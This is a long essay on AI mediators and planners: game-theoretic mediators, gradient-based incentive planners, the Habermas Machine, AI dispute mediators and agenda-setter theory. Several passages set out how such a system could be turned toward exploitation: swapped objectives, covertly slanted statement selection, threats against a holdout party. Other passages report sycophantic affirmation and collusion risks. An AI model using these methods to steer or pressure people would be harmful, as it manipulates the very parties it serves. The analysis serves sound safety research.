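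The submitted moves thus act as a disagreement point, which brings back the problem of threats. Suppose the outcome with the highest total gives 5 to player 1 and 2 to player 2. The mediator can't choose that outcome if player 2 would get 3 from the submitted moves, but it can if player 1 submits a more damaging move that would leave player 2 with 1. The mediator therefore rewards a player for planning harm, even though it plans none itself.

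In two-player games, a player never does worse by delegating a move to the mediator than by making the same move directly. McAleer and colleagues also proved that if both players delegate in an equilibrium without randomisation, their total payoff is at least as high as in any such equilibrium of the original game.

They then compared the two mediators in simulations with agents that learn by trial and error. In games with random payoffs, the Punishing Mediator did as well as the Pareto Mediator when there were two players with two moves each, but it did worse as the number of players or moves grew. When many players are still experimenting, they rarely all delegate at once, so the Punishing Mediator punishes most of the time. In games with many moves, very few agents delegated to it.

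Another simulation used Yelp reviews to estimate how much each user would like each of 300 restaurants in Massachusetts. When the estimates matched users' true preferences, the Pareto Mediator produced almost as much total utility as a central planner that assigned everyone a table. When private tastes outweighed the estimates, it did much better than the central planner, which often sent people to restaurants they didn't want. The mediator's guarantee that no delegator will be worse off depends on how accurately it estimates their utilities, but users whom it served badly could stop delegating.

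The last experiment used Cleanup, a game in which two agents collect apples that stop growing if nobody cleans a river. Each agent can also hurt the other with a beam. Agents with a Pareto Mediator learned to delegate every time, and both the average reward and the lower of the two rewards rose well above what they were without a mediator. Agents with a Punishing Mediator never learned to delegate, because when one tried delegating, the other usually didn't, and the punishment left both with low rewards. Their average reward was about the same as without a mediator, but the lower of the two rewards was much lower.

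McAleer and colleagues trained both mediators' policies for Cleanup with the same method and the same kind of neural network. They trained the Pareto Mediator's policy to maximise the sum of both agents' rewards, and the punishment policy to minimise the other agent's reward. Turning one into the other therefore took a new reward and retraining, but no new design. This is more work than turning DeepMind's honest Diplomacy agents into cheats, which needed no training.

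The Pareto Mediator gives up its leverage over people who stay out. In games with more than two players, staying out is sometimes weakly dominant, since an outsider can benefit from others' cooperation without contributing. The guarantee that no one is made worse off covers only those who have signed up, so the mediator, like the Nash product in Diplomacy, does not protect outsiders. If two competing shops delegate their prices and their customers do not take part, the mediator will raise both prices.

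### Language models that design their own mediators

Tewolde and colleagues tested mediators with six language models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two. The models played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a pricing game called the traveller's dilemma, and a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. The researchers prompted every model to maximise its own points.

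Each model first proposed a mediator by listing the moves the mediator would make for its delegators, depending on how many players delegated. The models voted on the proposals, and each then chose whether to delegate to the winner. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates, the average payoff rose from 0.07 without a mediator to 0.70 with one. By comparison, playing repeatedly with the same partner raised it to 0.59, and contracts under which players paid one another raised it to 0.80.

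Scores varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini scored about 0.86 with mediators, while the older GPT-4o scored 0.24. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best choice and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which better-scoring models gradually replaced worse ones, the average score rose to 1.00. Competition removed the models that failed to delegate, although it usually makes agents less cooperative in these games.

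In the traveller's dilemma and the trust game, however, no mediator of this kind can make delegating weakly dominant and also make both players cooperate when both delegate. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, each seller gets that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Suppose only seller 1 delegates. The mediator knows how many sellers have delegated but not what seller 2 is charging, so it has to use the same price whatever seller 2 charges. The best reply to a price of 5 is 4, and the best reply to 4 is 3, so any price the mediator uses will be one that seller 1 could have improved on alone against some price of seller 2's. The trust game has the same problem, because the first player should invest only if the second will share.

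Delegating can still be an equilibrium in these games, so a player does best to delegate if they expect the other player to delegate too. In the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, delegating was an equilibrium under 80% to 89% of the mediators the models proposed. The rates were about 22% lower in the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game, where the weaker models often proposed mediators that didn't work.

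A better-informed mediator could make delegating weakly dominant in both games. McAleer and colleagues' mediators see the outsiders' moves before choosing their own. A mediator with this information could always play the best reply to seller 2's price on a lone delegator's behalf. Seller 2 would then get at most 2 by staying out, compared with 5 if both delegated. The same information therefore makes delegating safe and lets the mediator undercut an outsider precisely.

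Each mediator in *CoopEval* is a short list of moves, with no objective and no counterpart model. The models that wrote the lists did the planning selfishly. Cooperation of this kind therefore does not require a welfare objective, at least when the designers will themselves play under the mediator they choose. It is also unclear how good the cooperation is for anyone else. In the traveller's dilemma, full cooperation means that both sellers charge the maximum, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that the methods they tested could support collusion.

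### A planner that steers what others learn

A planner can also let the players choose their own moves and change the rewards for those moves. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) built a planner that observes the moves of learning agents, then rewards or penalises each agent. It does this by predicting how each reward or penalty will change what the agents learn next.

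Each player i has a strategy with adjustable parameters θ_i. After playing, it changes these parameters in the direction that most increases its own expected payoff. That payoff is the sum of V_i, which comes from the game itself, and V_i^p, which comes from the planner and is negative if the planner fines it. The player's next learning step is

Δθ_i = η_i ∇_i (V_i + V_i^p),

where η_i is the size of the step and ∇_i is the direction of steepest increase as θ_i changes.

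The planner's objective is total welfare, V = V_1 + … + V_N. Its payments do not enter this total directly, so it can raise V only by changing what the players learn. It therefore estimates what V will be after everyone's next step:

V(θ + Δθ) ≈ V(θ) + Σ (Δθ_i)ᵀ ∇_i V.

It then adjusts the parameters of its own payment policy, θ_p, in the direction that most increases this estimate:

Δθ_p = η_p Σ η_i (∇_p ∇_i V_i^p)ᵀ ∇_i V.

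The last factor, ∇_i V, is the change in player i's strategy that would help the group most. The factor before it describes how a change in the payment policy would alter player i's next learning step. The planner multiplies the two to find which payments will push each player towards behaviour that helps the group.

In Baumann and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who cooperates therefore loses 1 and gives the other player 3, which adds 2 to the total. Without the planner, both players learn to defect. If the planner pays a player more than 1 for cooperating, that player starts learning to cooperate.

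Baumann and colleagues ran this game and two others. In Chicken, a player does better to cooperate if the other defects; in Stag Hunt, a player does better to cooperate if the other does too. The players started with a 25% chance of cooperating and learned over 4,000 rounds. The table gives the probability of mutual cooperation at the end, averaged over ten runs:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
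|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 rounds after switching the planner off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Planner that can only redistribute | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Planner that works from estimated payoffs | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

The planner was very effective, but in the prisoner's dilemma the effect disappeared once the planner stopped. The players reliably kept cooperating without it only in Stag Hunt, where cooperation is already an equilibrium.

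In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner began by rewarding cooperation. Once cooperation was common, punishing the occasional defection cost less than rewarding every cooperator, so the planner stopped the rewards and kept only the punishment. The money changing hands fell towards zero as defection became rare. A planner with a welfare objective thus learned the arrangement that game theorists had designed by hand, in which a threat that is seldom carried out sustains cooperation.

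The planner's objective also leaves out the harm its fines do, because V adds up only the payoffs from the game, not what the planner gives or takes. Baumann and colleagues did subtract a small amount for large interventions, but that amount is the same for a payment as for a fine of equal size. The planner would therefore count a heavily fined player as no worse off than before.

### Replacing the welfare objective

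The derivation works for any objective G that varies smoothly with the players' strategies and does not depend directly on the planner's payments, whether or not G measures welfare. Replacing the welfare measure V with G changes the last factor in the update from ∇_i V to ∇_i G but does not change the prediction of each player's learning.

Suppose the planner's objective G is player 1's payoff alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, player 2's cooperation raises G by 3 and player 1's own cooperation lowers it by 1. The planner would then pay player 2 to cooperate and encourage player 1 to defect, moving them towards an outcome where player 1 gets a payoff of 4 from the game and player 2 gets 0. If G were the negative of total welfare, the planner would pay both to defect. These are inferences from the mathematics, because Baumann and colleagues tested only the welfare objective.

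Related work makes the inference credible. Baumann and colleagues took their idea from Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, an earlier algorithm in which an agent uses its own moves to shape an opponent's learning to its own advantage. In effect, they had already made the reverse substitution, replacing the agent's own advantage with the parties' welfare. In a later thesis, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann notes that an individual agent could use the same kind of reasoning about others' learning, and may want to exploit its opponent as well as cooperate with it. The closest experiment is Garcia Segura and colleagues' steering model, which learned to exploit or to cooperate depending on its payoffs, but it worked through its moves rather than payments.

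Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, studied players whose software agents pay other players' agents to influence what they learn. Players generally gained by making such payments, and in a broad class of games everyone ended up better off. In common types of auction, however, the payments led bidders to collude, and the auctioneer's revenue was low or close to nothing.

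In other steering methods, the planner's method is even more clearly separate from its goal. *Steering the Herd* (2025) models a planner that controls the precision of the information each agent receives. An altruistic planner wants the agents to make the correct choice, while a biased one wants them to choose a particular option whether or not it is correct. Both planners see the same history and influence the agents in the same way, but they differ in their objectives and costs. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026), a planner learns what self-interested agents care about while using incentives to move them towards an intended pattern of behaviour. Within a certain range, each response from an agent corresponds to exactly one incentive. The planner aims to lower a social cost, but once it has learned this correspondence, it could find the incentive for any other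 response in that range.

Restricting the planner's information would be harder to undo. In their main experiments, Baumann and colleagues gave the planner exact knowledge of the players' payoffs and how they learned. When it had to work from estimates, mutual cooperation fell to 61.3% in the prisoner's dilemma. They suggest that a planner could infer a player's strategy from its moves, but did not test this in these experiments. Hiding the players' inner workings would presumably weaken exploitative and cooperative planners to a similar degree.

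### Harm that raises the total

A planner that maximises the sum of utilities will not harm a party if the victim loses more than everyone else gains. This rules out spite, and also most theft and sabotage, where the damage is usually larger than the profit. Nor will the planner carry out a punishment that lowers the sum now and brings no later benefit. But the outcome with the largest sum can still leave one party with a loss, as in Bill and Jack's barter.

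Ivanov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train mediators to maximise the total reward of the players who joined. In one of their games, a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, the highest total required sacrificing one player, and the agents refused to delegate. Adding constraints that gave each agent a reason to join produced better results. The agents' freedom to refuse protected them because it forced the designers to take each agent's interests into account. Ivanov and colleagues also varied how long a decision to delegate was binding. Longer commitments gave the mediator more power to raise the total, but they make a player who is losing out wait longer to leave.

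The players in Baumann's experiments could not opt out in this way. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* tests the planner in the Coin Game, where two agents move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. Each coin is worth 1 to whoever picks it up, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2. If both agents take every coin they can, each averages 0. With the planner, the total ended at least somewhat above 0 over five training runs, but in one run one of the agents did much worse than 0. Baumann suggests that the planner may have been rewarding or punishing the agents for picking up coins of any colour, so that one of them ended up with more coins. The reported rewards leave out the planner's payments, which may have made up some of the loss. Any such compensation would have been accidental, because the planner's objective included only the total.

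Requiring consent gives the parties some protection, but it also gives a welfare maximiser a reason to plan against any party that withholds it. Suppose three towns are negotiating over a waste incinerator that would leave two of them better off by 4 each and the third worse off by 5. The total gain is 3, so a welfare-maximising mediator wants the deal. If the third town has to agree, the mediator gains by finding whatever will make it sign, such as a misleading forecast or a threat to exclude it from another agreement. A threat that works does not reduce the total, because nobody has to carry it out. The mediator could instead have the other two towns pay the third 6 between them, which would leave all three better off. But moving money between towns does not change the total, so the objective gives the mediator no reason to prefer compensation to pressure.

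## The Habermas Machine and other AI mediators that only make proposals

A mediator that only makes proposals cannot punish or pay the parties, but it can choose whichever proposal best serves its objective. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements on political questions for people with different views to endorse. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with more than 5,000 people in the UK. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

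### How the system chooses a statement

A group of about five people receives a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each person writes a short opinion in private. The participants never talk to one another. A language model with 70 billion parameters reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group. A second model, with 1.4 billion parameters, uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates. The system then picks a winner by combining the predicted rankings with a voting rule called the Schulze method. This rule prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, which matters because a language model often writes several versions of the same statement.

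The system repeats this process to produce several statements. The participants themselves then rank the statements, and the same voting rule picks the winner. Each participant writes a private critique of the winner, and the system uses the critiques to write revised statements. The participants rank those too, then choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

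DeepMind trained the smaller model on earlier participants' rankings. It gives each statement *s* a score r_i(s) for participant *i*, and the scores determine how likely that participant is to prefer *s* to another statement *t*:

P(i prefers s to t) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_i(t) − r_i(s))).

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If *s* scores one point higher, it is 73%.

### An approval objective and a model of each participant

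The Habermas Machine is a small planner. Its possible actions are 16 candidate statements, and the participants' predicted rankings of them serve as its counterparts' replies. Its objective is to choose the statement that wins an election based on those rankings. It only makes proposals, since its statements bind nobody, and it is designed to find a statement the participants approve of. But it has a counterpart model for every participant.

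The simulated election relies on that model, and a later paper by the system's makers, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), credits the election with most of the system's success in winning endorsement. A designer who removed the counterpart model to prevent misuse would therefore lose much of the benefit. However, the model predicts only how people will rank statements, not how reading a statement will change their minds.

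Building such a model required task-specific training data. According to *habermas machine*, an explainer on LessWrong, the small model predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger model that had not been trained for the task. DeepMind has published the training data, so others can build a similar predictor and use it for a different objective.

Maximising approval in an election is also different from maximising welfare. Suppose three members of a group rate statement A at 7 out of 7 and the other two rate it at 1, while all five rate statement B at 6. B has the higher sum (30 against 23) and the higher product. But three of the five people prefer A, so A wins the election. Tessler, Evans and colleagues favour rankings because adding up ratings assumes that one person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's, and may reward people who exaggerate. However,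 the voting rule does not protect a minority by itself, so any protection has to come from the candidate statements and the critiques.

A participant's influence also depends on how well the system predicts that person's preferences. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that language models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, in which case the simulated election would misrepresent their votes. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. This would make the counterpart model more accurate and show people what the mediator assumes about them.

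### The comparison with human mediators

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and had one member of each group write statements. These mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. They received instructions and earned a bonus for each statement that the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for their extra length of about 20 words. Participants did not critique the statements in this experiment.

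A separate panel of 155 people judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion than those written by amateurs. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The machine's advantage over amateurs therefore seems to lie more in its writing than in its fairness.

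In experiments with critiques, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have liked it more just because they had worked on it for longer. Tessler and colleagues therefore gave another 50 groups some revised statements written with access to the critiques and some written without. The groups ranked the statements written with access to the critiques higher.

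### How participants' opinions changed

DeepMind trained the system only to win endorsement, but people's opinions on the questions changed too. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement in each group by subtracting the smaller side's percentage of members from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scores 60. Across 349 groups, agreement rose by about eight points on average. In the first of three cohorts, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

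Another 75 groups read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change. The group statements therefore probably brought people together, rather than contact with other views alone. Human mediators seem to have had a similar effect in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement. So a planner that can only make proposals can still change what its counterparts think, even if nobody gave it that goal.

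Tessler and colleagues estimated how much weight the group statements gave to minority and majority opinions by using a language model to place each opinion and statement on a scale from "disagree" to "agree". Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, presumably because people in the minority had more to criticise.

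Participants' own opinions tended to shift toward the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the cohort, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Some people in the minority may have been persuaded by a better argument, and others may have given way once they saw their objection acknowledged in the statement. The measurements fit either explanation.

Having an AI pass on people's views can also have drawbacks. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports that when an AI conveyed the messages of people in the minority, they became hidden sources of input and felt they had less influence and less responsibility for their own ideas.

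The last experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. The assembly heard no expert testimony, and every group used the mediator, so it is hard to say how much of these shifts the mediator caused.

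Tessler and colleagues checked whether a bias in the system could explain the shifts. They found no evidence that groups moved further towards "agree" when more of their statements leaned that way. This result counts against a crude bias, but the test would not detect subtler persuasion, such as a balanced statement that gives one side its best arguments and the other its weakest.

### Perceived objectivity and unnoticed steering

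Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg responded to the study in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, they argue that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood design choices such as its ranking method. Tessler and colleagues had told participants that an algorithm wrote the statements. Someone who thinks such a statement is an impartial calculation may endorse it or move towards it for that reason alone. But the result depends on the designers' choices. In the example with statements A and B, a different voting rule would have selected B, and a participant who saw only A could not know this.

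The researchers do not appear to have replied to the letter. Tessler, Evans and colleagues do not cite it, and they discuss the opposite problem, that people may distrust a statement because it comes from an algorithm. They propose explaining clearly how the system works, which would also partly answer Cohen and Kugelberg's objection.

The evidence that people see machines as objective is mixed. The experiment in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* compared people who thought they were talking to an AI with people who thought they were talking to a human. On average, those who saw the AI label considered their partner less neutral. But within that group, those who believed more strongly that machines are objective changed their beliefs more. Perceived objectivity could therefore sway some participants without giving AI mediators an advantage overall.

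An experiment with real money provides better evidence that a mediator can shift outcomes while people trust it. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people discuss in groups of three how to divide donations among charities, with $7,200 at stake in total. Language models facilitated many of the discussions, which lasted up to five minutes each. The models did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having a facilitator. The main reason they gave was inclusiveness, although participation was no more equal with a facilitator than without one.

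The facilitators were meant to help the discussion along without favouring a charity, but they also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions. The analysis of these shifts was exploratory, so they need to be confirmed. If they are, a mediator's popularity is a poor guide to whether it is steering people.

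Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that participants in DeepMind's experiments almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. They write that an AI mediator should not "manipulate participants into agreement", and stress that people remain free to criticise and reject its proposals. That freedom protects people from proposals they can see are bad for them, but protects them less from influence they do not notice.

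Tessler, Evans and colleagues also warn that one-to-one coaching carries an added risk of manipulation because it builds rapport. They want researchers to test what happens when participants misstate their opinions to skew the result, because the system treats every opinion as sincere. They leave open who should train and deploy the mediator.

Other critics question whether approval is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) concludes from several critiques that endorsement is not enough to show that a deliberation went well, and that participants must also be able to trace and contest how the system represents them. According to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), Habermas said that the researchers had misunderstood his theory.

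### AI mediators in a dispute over a refund

Each side in a dispute stands to lose from the other's gains, so a mediator's knowledge of the parties is more dangerous there than in a discussion of the voting age. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) ran 164 disputes between a human seller and GPT-4o, which played a buyer who believed the seller had sent the wrong basketball jersey. They argued over a refund, apologies and the hostile reviews each had posted about the other. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had a human mediator from a crowdsourcing site, and some had none. The mediator could send a message after each disputant's message, but only the disputants could make a deal or walk away.

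Each side divided 100 points among the issues by importance, and the mediator saw both lists. The AI buyer always gave 57 points to a refund and 14 to keeping its review online. Suppose a seller gives 60 points to having that review removed and 10 to avoiding a refund. If the seller gives the refund and the buyer removes the review, the buyer gets 57 points from these two issues and the seller gets 60. If the seller refuses the refund and the review stays, the buyer gets 14 and the seller gets 10.

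The AI mediator suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. The sellers' messages also became less negative after it intervened, by another language model's scoring, while the human mediators had no significant effect. The results for the deals themselves were weaker:

| | AI mediator | No mediator | Human mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 59 | 50 |
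| Ended without a deal | 47.3% | 54.2% | 58.0% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. Hale and Gratch also tested whether the AI mediator raised the two sides' combined score more than the human mediators did when the sides' priorities differed enough to allow good trades. It seemed to, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The test left out the disputes without a mediator, so it does not show that an AI mediator is better than none. The human mediators were also novices, and people may behave differently when both disputants are human.

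The mediator's cooperative objective came from its instructions to be neutral and to guide the parties to a voluntary agreement. The two lists of priorities would be just as useful to a mediator that favoured the buyer. Such a mediator could exploit how badly the seller wanted the review removed by proposing that the seller give a full refund, retract their own review and apologise in return. The seller might well accept, because walking away scores zero.

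### Private preparation with one party

Mediators often meet each party alone before a negotiation. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, built an AI system to hold these meetings and tested it with students preparing for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. In the first study, 20 students talked to the AI for eight to ten minutes and 18 talked to a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome rose significantly in both groups.

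One part of the system estimated each student's priorities, emotional state and willingness to cooperate, with 36% less error than the human mediators. So, at least in this simple scenario, an AI can use a short, friendly conversation to model its counterpart more accurately than a professional does.

The AI was also too agreeable. It affirmed what the student had said in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the human mediators. After talking to the AI, students rated the disputed issues 0.20 points more important on a five-point scale, whereas those who talked to a human rated them 0.36 points less important. Flattery may make people trust a mediator while making them harder to reconcile, but the study was too small to show that flattery caused the difference.

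In a second study with 22 students, Bergen and Kraus told the system to challenge vague answers and affirm less, and had a separate module review each message more strictly. The rate of affirmation fell to 16.8%. Students still became more confident about negotiating, but their trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly. If the mediator were trained to maximise trust or satisfaction, it might learn to flatter again.

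The system had no information about what the fictional roommates wanted, so it could not use their priorities against them, but it also could not find trades. This protection may not last in practice, because Bergen and Kraus plan to run the system for all the parties to a dispute and give the combined reports to a human mediator. They have not yet tested whether this preparation leads to better agreements, since no negotiation followed the sessions.

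### Mediators with other objectives

These experiments measured approval, agreement, emotion and trust with mediators that were meant to help. None tested what the same mediators could do with an adversarial objective. DeepMind's Diplomacy researchers, by contrast, made their own negotiating agents cheat and measured the damage.

The closest thing to such a test is *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), which studied the Habermas Machine's predecessor. It compared several welfare functions for choosing among candidate statements, from one that counted everyone equally to one that considered only the most dissatisfied person. The choice of function made no reliable difference to either the average or the lowest agreement rating. The language model that wrote the candidates had learned from good consensus statements. All the objectives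 were cooperative, but the result suggests that changing the objective may do little if the candidates are much alike.

An operator could try to push a group towards one side with tools that the Habermas Machine's makers already have. Their scale from "disagree" to "agree" measures which way a statement leans, and their smaller model predicts who will approve of it. Among the candidate statements likely to win the group's vote, the operator could select the one that leaned furthest towards the favoured side. This would need no retraining, although the effect might be slight with only 16 similar candidates. Prompting or training the larger model to write slanted candidates would give the operator more to choose from.

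An experiment could measure this by assigning some groups to the ordinary mediator and others to one with a hidden preference for one side. Researchers would compare how far opinions moved in each condition and check whether participants liked the biased mediator less. If they liked it just as much, their approval would not protect them against its bias.

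## What can be gained by making proposals alone

A propose-only planner such as the Habermas Machine cannot impose an outcome, but it decides which options the parties consider. Political scientists and economists have long studied people in a similar position, such as committee chairs, school boards and prosecutors, and have calculated how much a selfish proposer can gain. That gain depends most on who has to agree and what they believe will happen if they refuse.

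### A single take-it-or-leave-it offer

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied officials who propose a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If voters reject it, a fallback applies, such as last year's budget or no spending. Romer and Rosenthal called the official an agenda setter and assumed that this official wants to spend as much as possible and knows what every voter wants.

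Suppose the result depends on one voter whose ideal budget is 50, and who likes other budgets less the further they are from 50. If the fallback is 20, this voter will accept anything up to 80, which is as far from 50 as 20 is. The setter therefore proposes 80 and gets it. If other officials could make proposals too, one of them could offer 50 and win, so the setter's monopoly raises the budget by 30.

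If a voter's ideal budget is m and the fallback q is lower, the setter can get at most 2m − q. When m is 50, a fallback of 40 limits the setter to 60, while a fallback of zero allows up to 100. Voters can therefore be better off if an official may spend some money without asking them. If the official could spend 40 this way, the voter would choose between 40 and at most 60, and either is better for this voter than 80.

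On this basis, Romer and Rosenthal warned that reforms requiring agencies to justify their budgets from zero could help an agency whose work voters consider essential, because the alternative to its proposal would be no service at all. They also suggested a test in Oregon, where a school district's fallback budget depended on how much it had spent in 1916. Districts that had spent little then should now be spending more.

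In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the setter takes as much as it can without making the deciding voter worse off than under the fallback, which the law sets. A planner that could make the fallback worse for the voter would get more, like the bargainers who choose threats in Nash's later theory. The setter also makes only one offer. If the voter expected a better one later, they might hold out for it.

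### A sequence of majority votes

A setter has much more power under majority voting if it can make several proposals in a row. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, considered policies that differ in two or more ways, such as spending on schools and on roads. Each voter has an ideal policy and prefers whichever option is closer to it. McKelvey proved that if every policy loses a majority vote to some other policy, a chain of proposals connects any policy to any other, and each proposal in the chain beats the one before.

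An unbeaten policy is very unlikely to exist. With two issues and an odd number of voters, it would have to lie on every line that divides the voters' ideal points in half. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to a much wider range of preferences. A chain of majority votes can end at a policy that every voter likes less than some other available policy.

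Dividing money shows how this works. Ann, Ben and Cara have 100 to share, and each cares only about their own part. A setter who favours Ann makes three proposals:

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 34 | 33 | 33 | |
| First proposal | 50 | 50 | 0 | Ann and Ben |
| Second proposal | 60 | 0 | 40 | Ann and Cara |
| Third proposal | 99 | 1 | 0 | Ann and Ben |

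Every proposal wins by two votes to one, and Ben and Cara's combined share falls from 66 to 1. Both would now vote to return to the starting point, but only the setter can propose it.

*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) sets out what a setter needs for this kind of control. The setter must know everyone's preferences and be free to hold as many votes as it likes, in any order. Voters must support a proposal even if they only slightly prefer it, and must treat each vote as if it were the last. Even then, moving a policy away from the centre of opinion can take an impractically large number of votes, especially when the voters' preferences come close to producing a policy that no other could beat.

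Some of these limits would restrain a human chairperson more than an AI planner. A chairperson can only guess at many of the voters' preferences, but a planner with a good model of its counterparts could estimate them and search for a short chain.

Putting the status quo into the last vote, as legislatures in Britain and the United States normally do, is a simple change that gives better protection. If the winning proposal had to face the original division at the end, 99 for Ann would lose, because Ben and Cara would both vote against it. The setter's best option would be to give Ann 66, Ben 34 and Cara nothing, which still treats Cara badly but gives Ann far less.

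### Voters who look ahead

Ben and Cara could also protect themselves by working out where the votes lead. If they vote against all three proposals, each keeps 33. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved in 1984 that when voters have such foresight, a setter who must announce every proposal in advance cannot reach any policy that the status quo "covers". The status quo covers a policy if it beats both that policy and everything that policy beats.

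But foresight protects voters much less if the setter can see the result of each vote before making its next proposal. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) prove that such a setter can often get its favourite outcome even if every voter looks ahead perfectly.

Suppose the starting division is the same, but the setter wants all 100 for itself and has three rounds of voting to get it. It proposes taking Ann's share first, then Ben's, then Cara's. By the last vote Ann and Ben have nothing, so a penny each is enough to get them to vote for taking Cara's 33.

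Ann and Ben could foresee this at the first vote, but rejecting the proposal would not protect them, because the setter could use the two remaining votes to take both their shares and leave only Cara with hers. Since they end up with almost nothing either way, a penny each wins their support for the first proposal too, and they have the same reason to support the second. Together, Ann and Ben have enough votes to stop the setter, but neither gains by refusing at any single step.

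The result applies whenever every outcome except the setter's favourite has an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues show that this condition almost always holds when a policy has three or more independent parts, and that adding side payments to any dispute makes it hold. A mediator could therefore gain power by bundling issues or offering compensation, though both can also help people reach a fair deal.

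The setter also needs a deadline, because its power is much weaker if the voters can always reopen the question. Requiring a mediator to publish its whole sequence of proposals in advance would also limit that power, though not completely. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* notes that results like Shepsle and Weingast's assume a particular type of agenda, and shows that a setter has more influence over voters who look ahead when it can use all the types of agenda that parliamentary practice allows.

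A unanimity rule stops the original sequence at its first step, because Cara would lose 33 and can refuse. It also stops every other redistribution, since nobody can gain part of a fixed 100 unless somebody else loses it. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues' theorem about dividing money does not apply here, because it covers only voting rules under which no individual has a veto, and under unanimity everyone has one. However, unanimity protects an unfair starting point as much as a fair one. If Ann began with 99, she could veto any proposal that reduced her share.

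### Honest evidence that favours one side

So far, everyone has known what each proposal would give them. A proposer can gain more if it also controls what people learn. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report all results truthfully. The judge knows this, and convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Before the investigation, both think there is a 30% chance the defendant is guilty.

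Without any evidence, the judge acquits everyone. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating result then means that a defendant is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts all 60 people incriminated.

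The judge makes the right decision in 70 of these cases by convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. Acquitting everyone would also have been right in 70 cases. The investigation produces real information, but only the prosecutor benefits from it.

There is a limit to this kind of persuasion. If the judge reasons correctly, the average of the judge's beliefs after the investigation must equal the belief beforehand:

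0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%.

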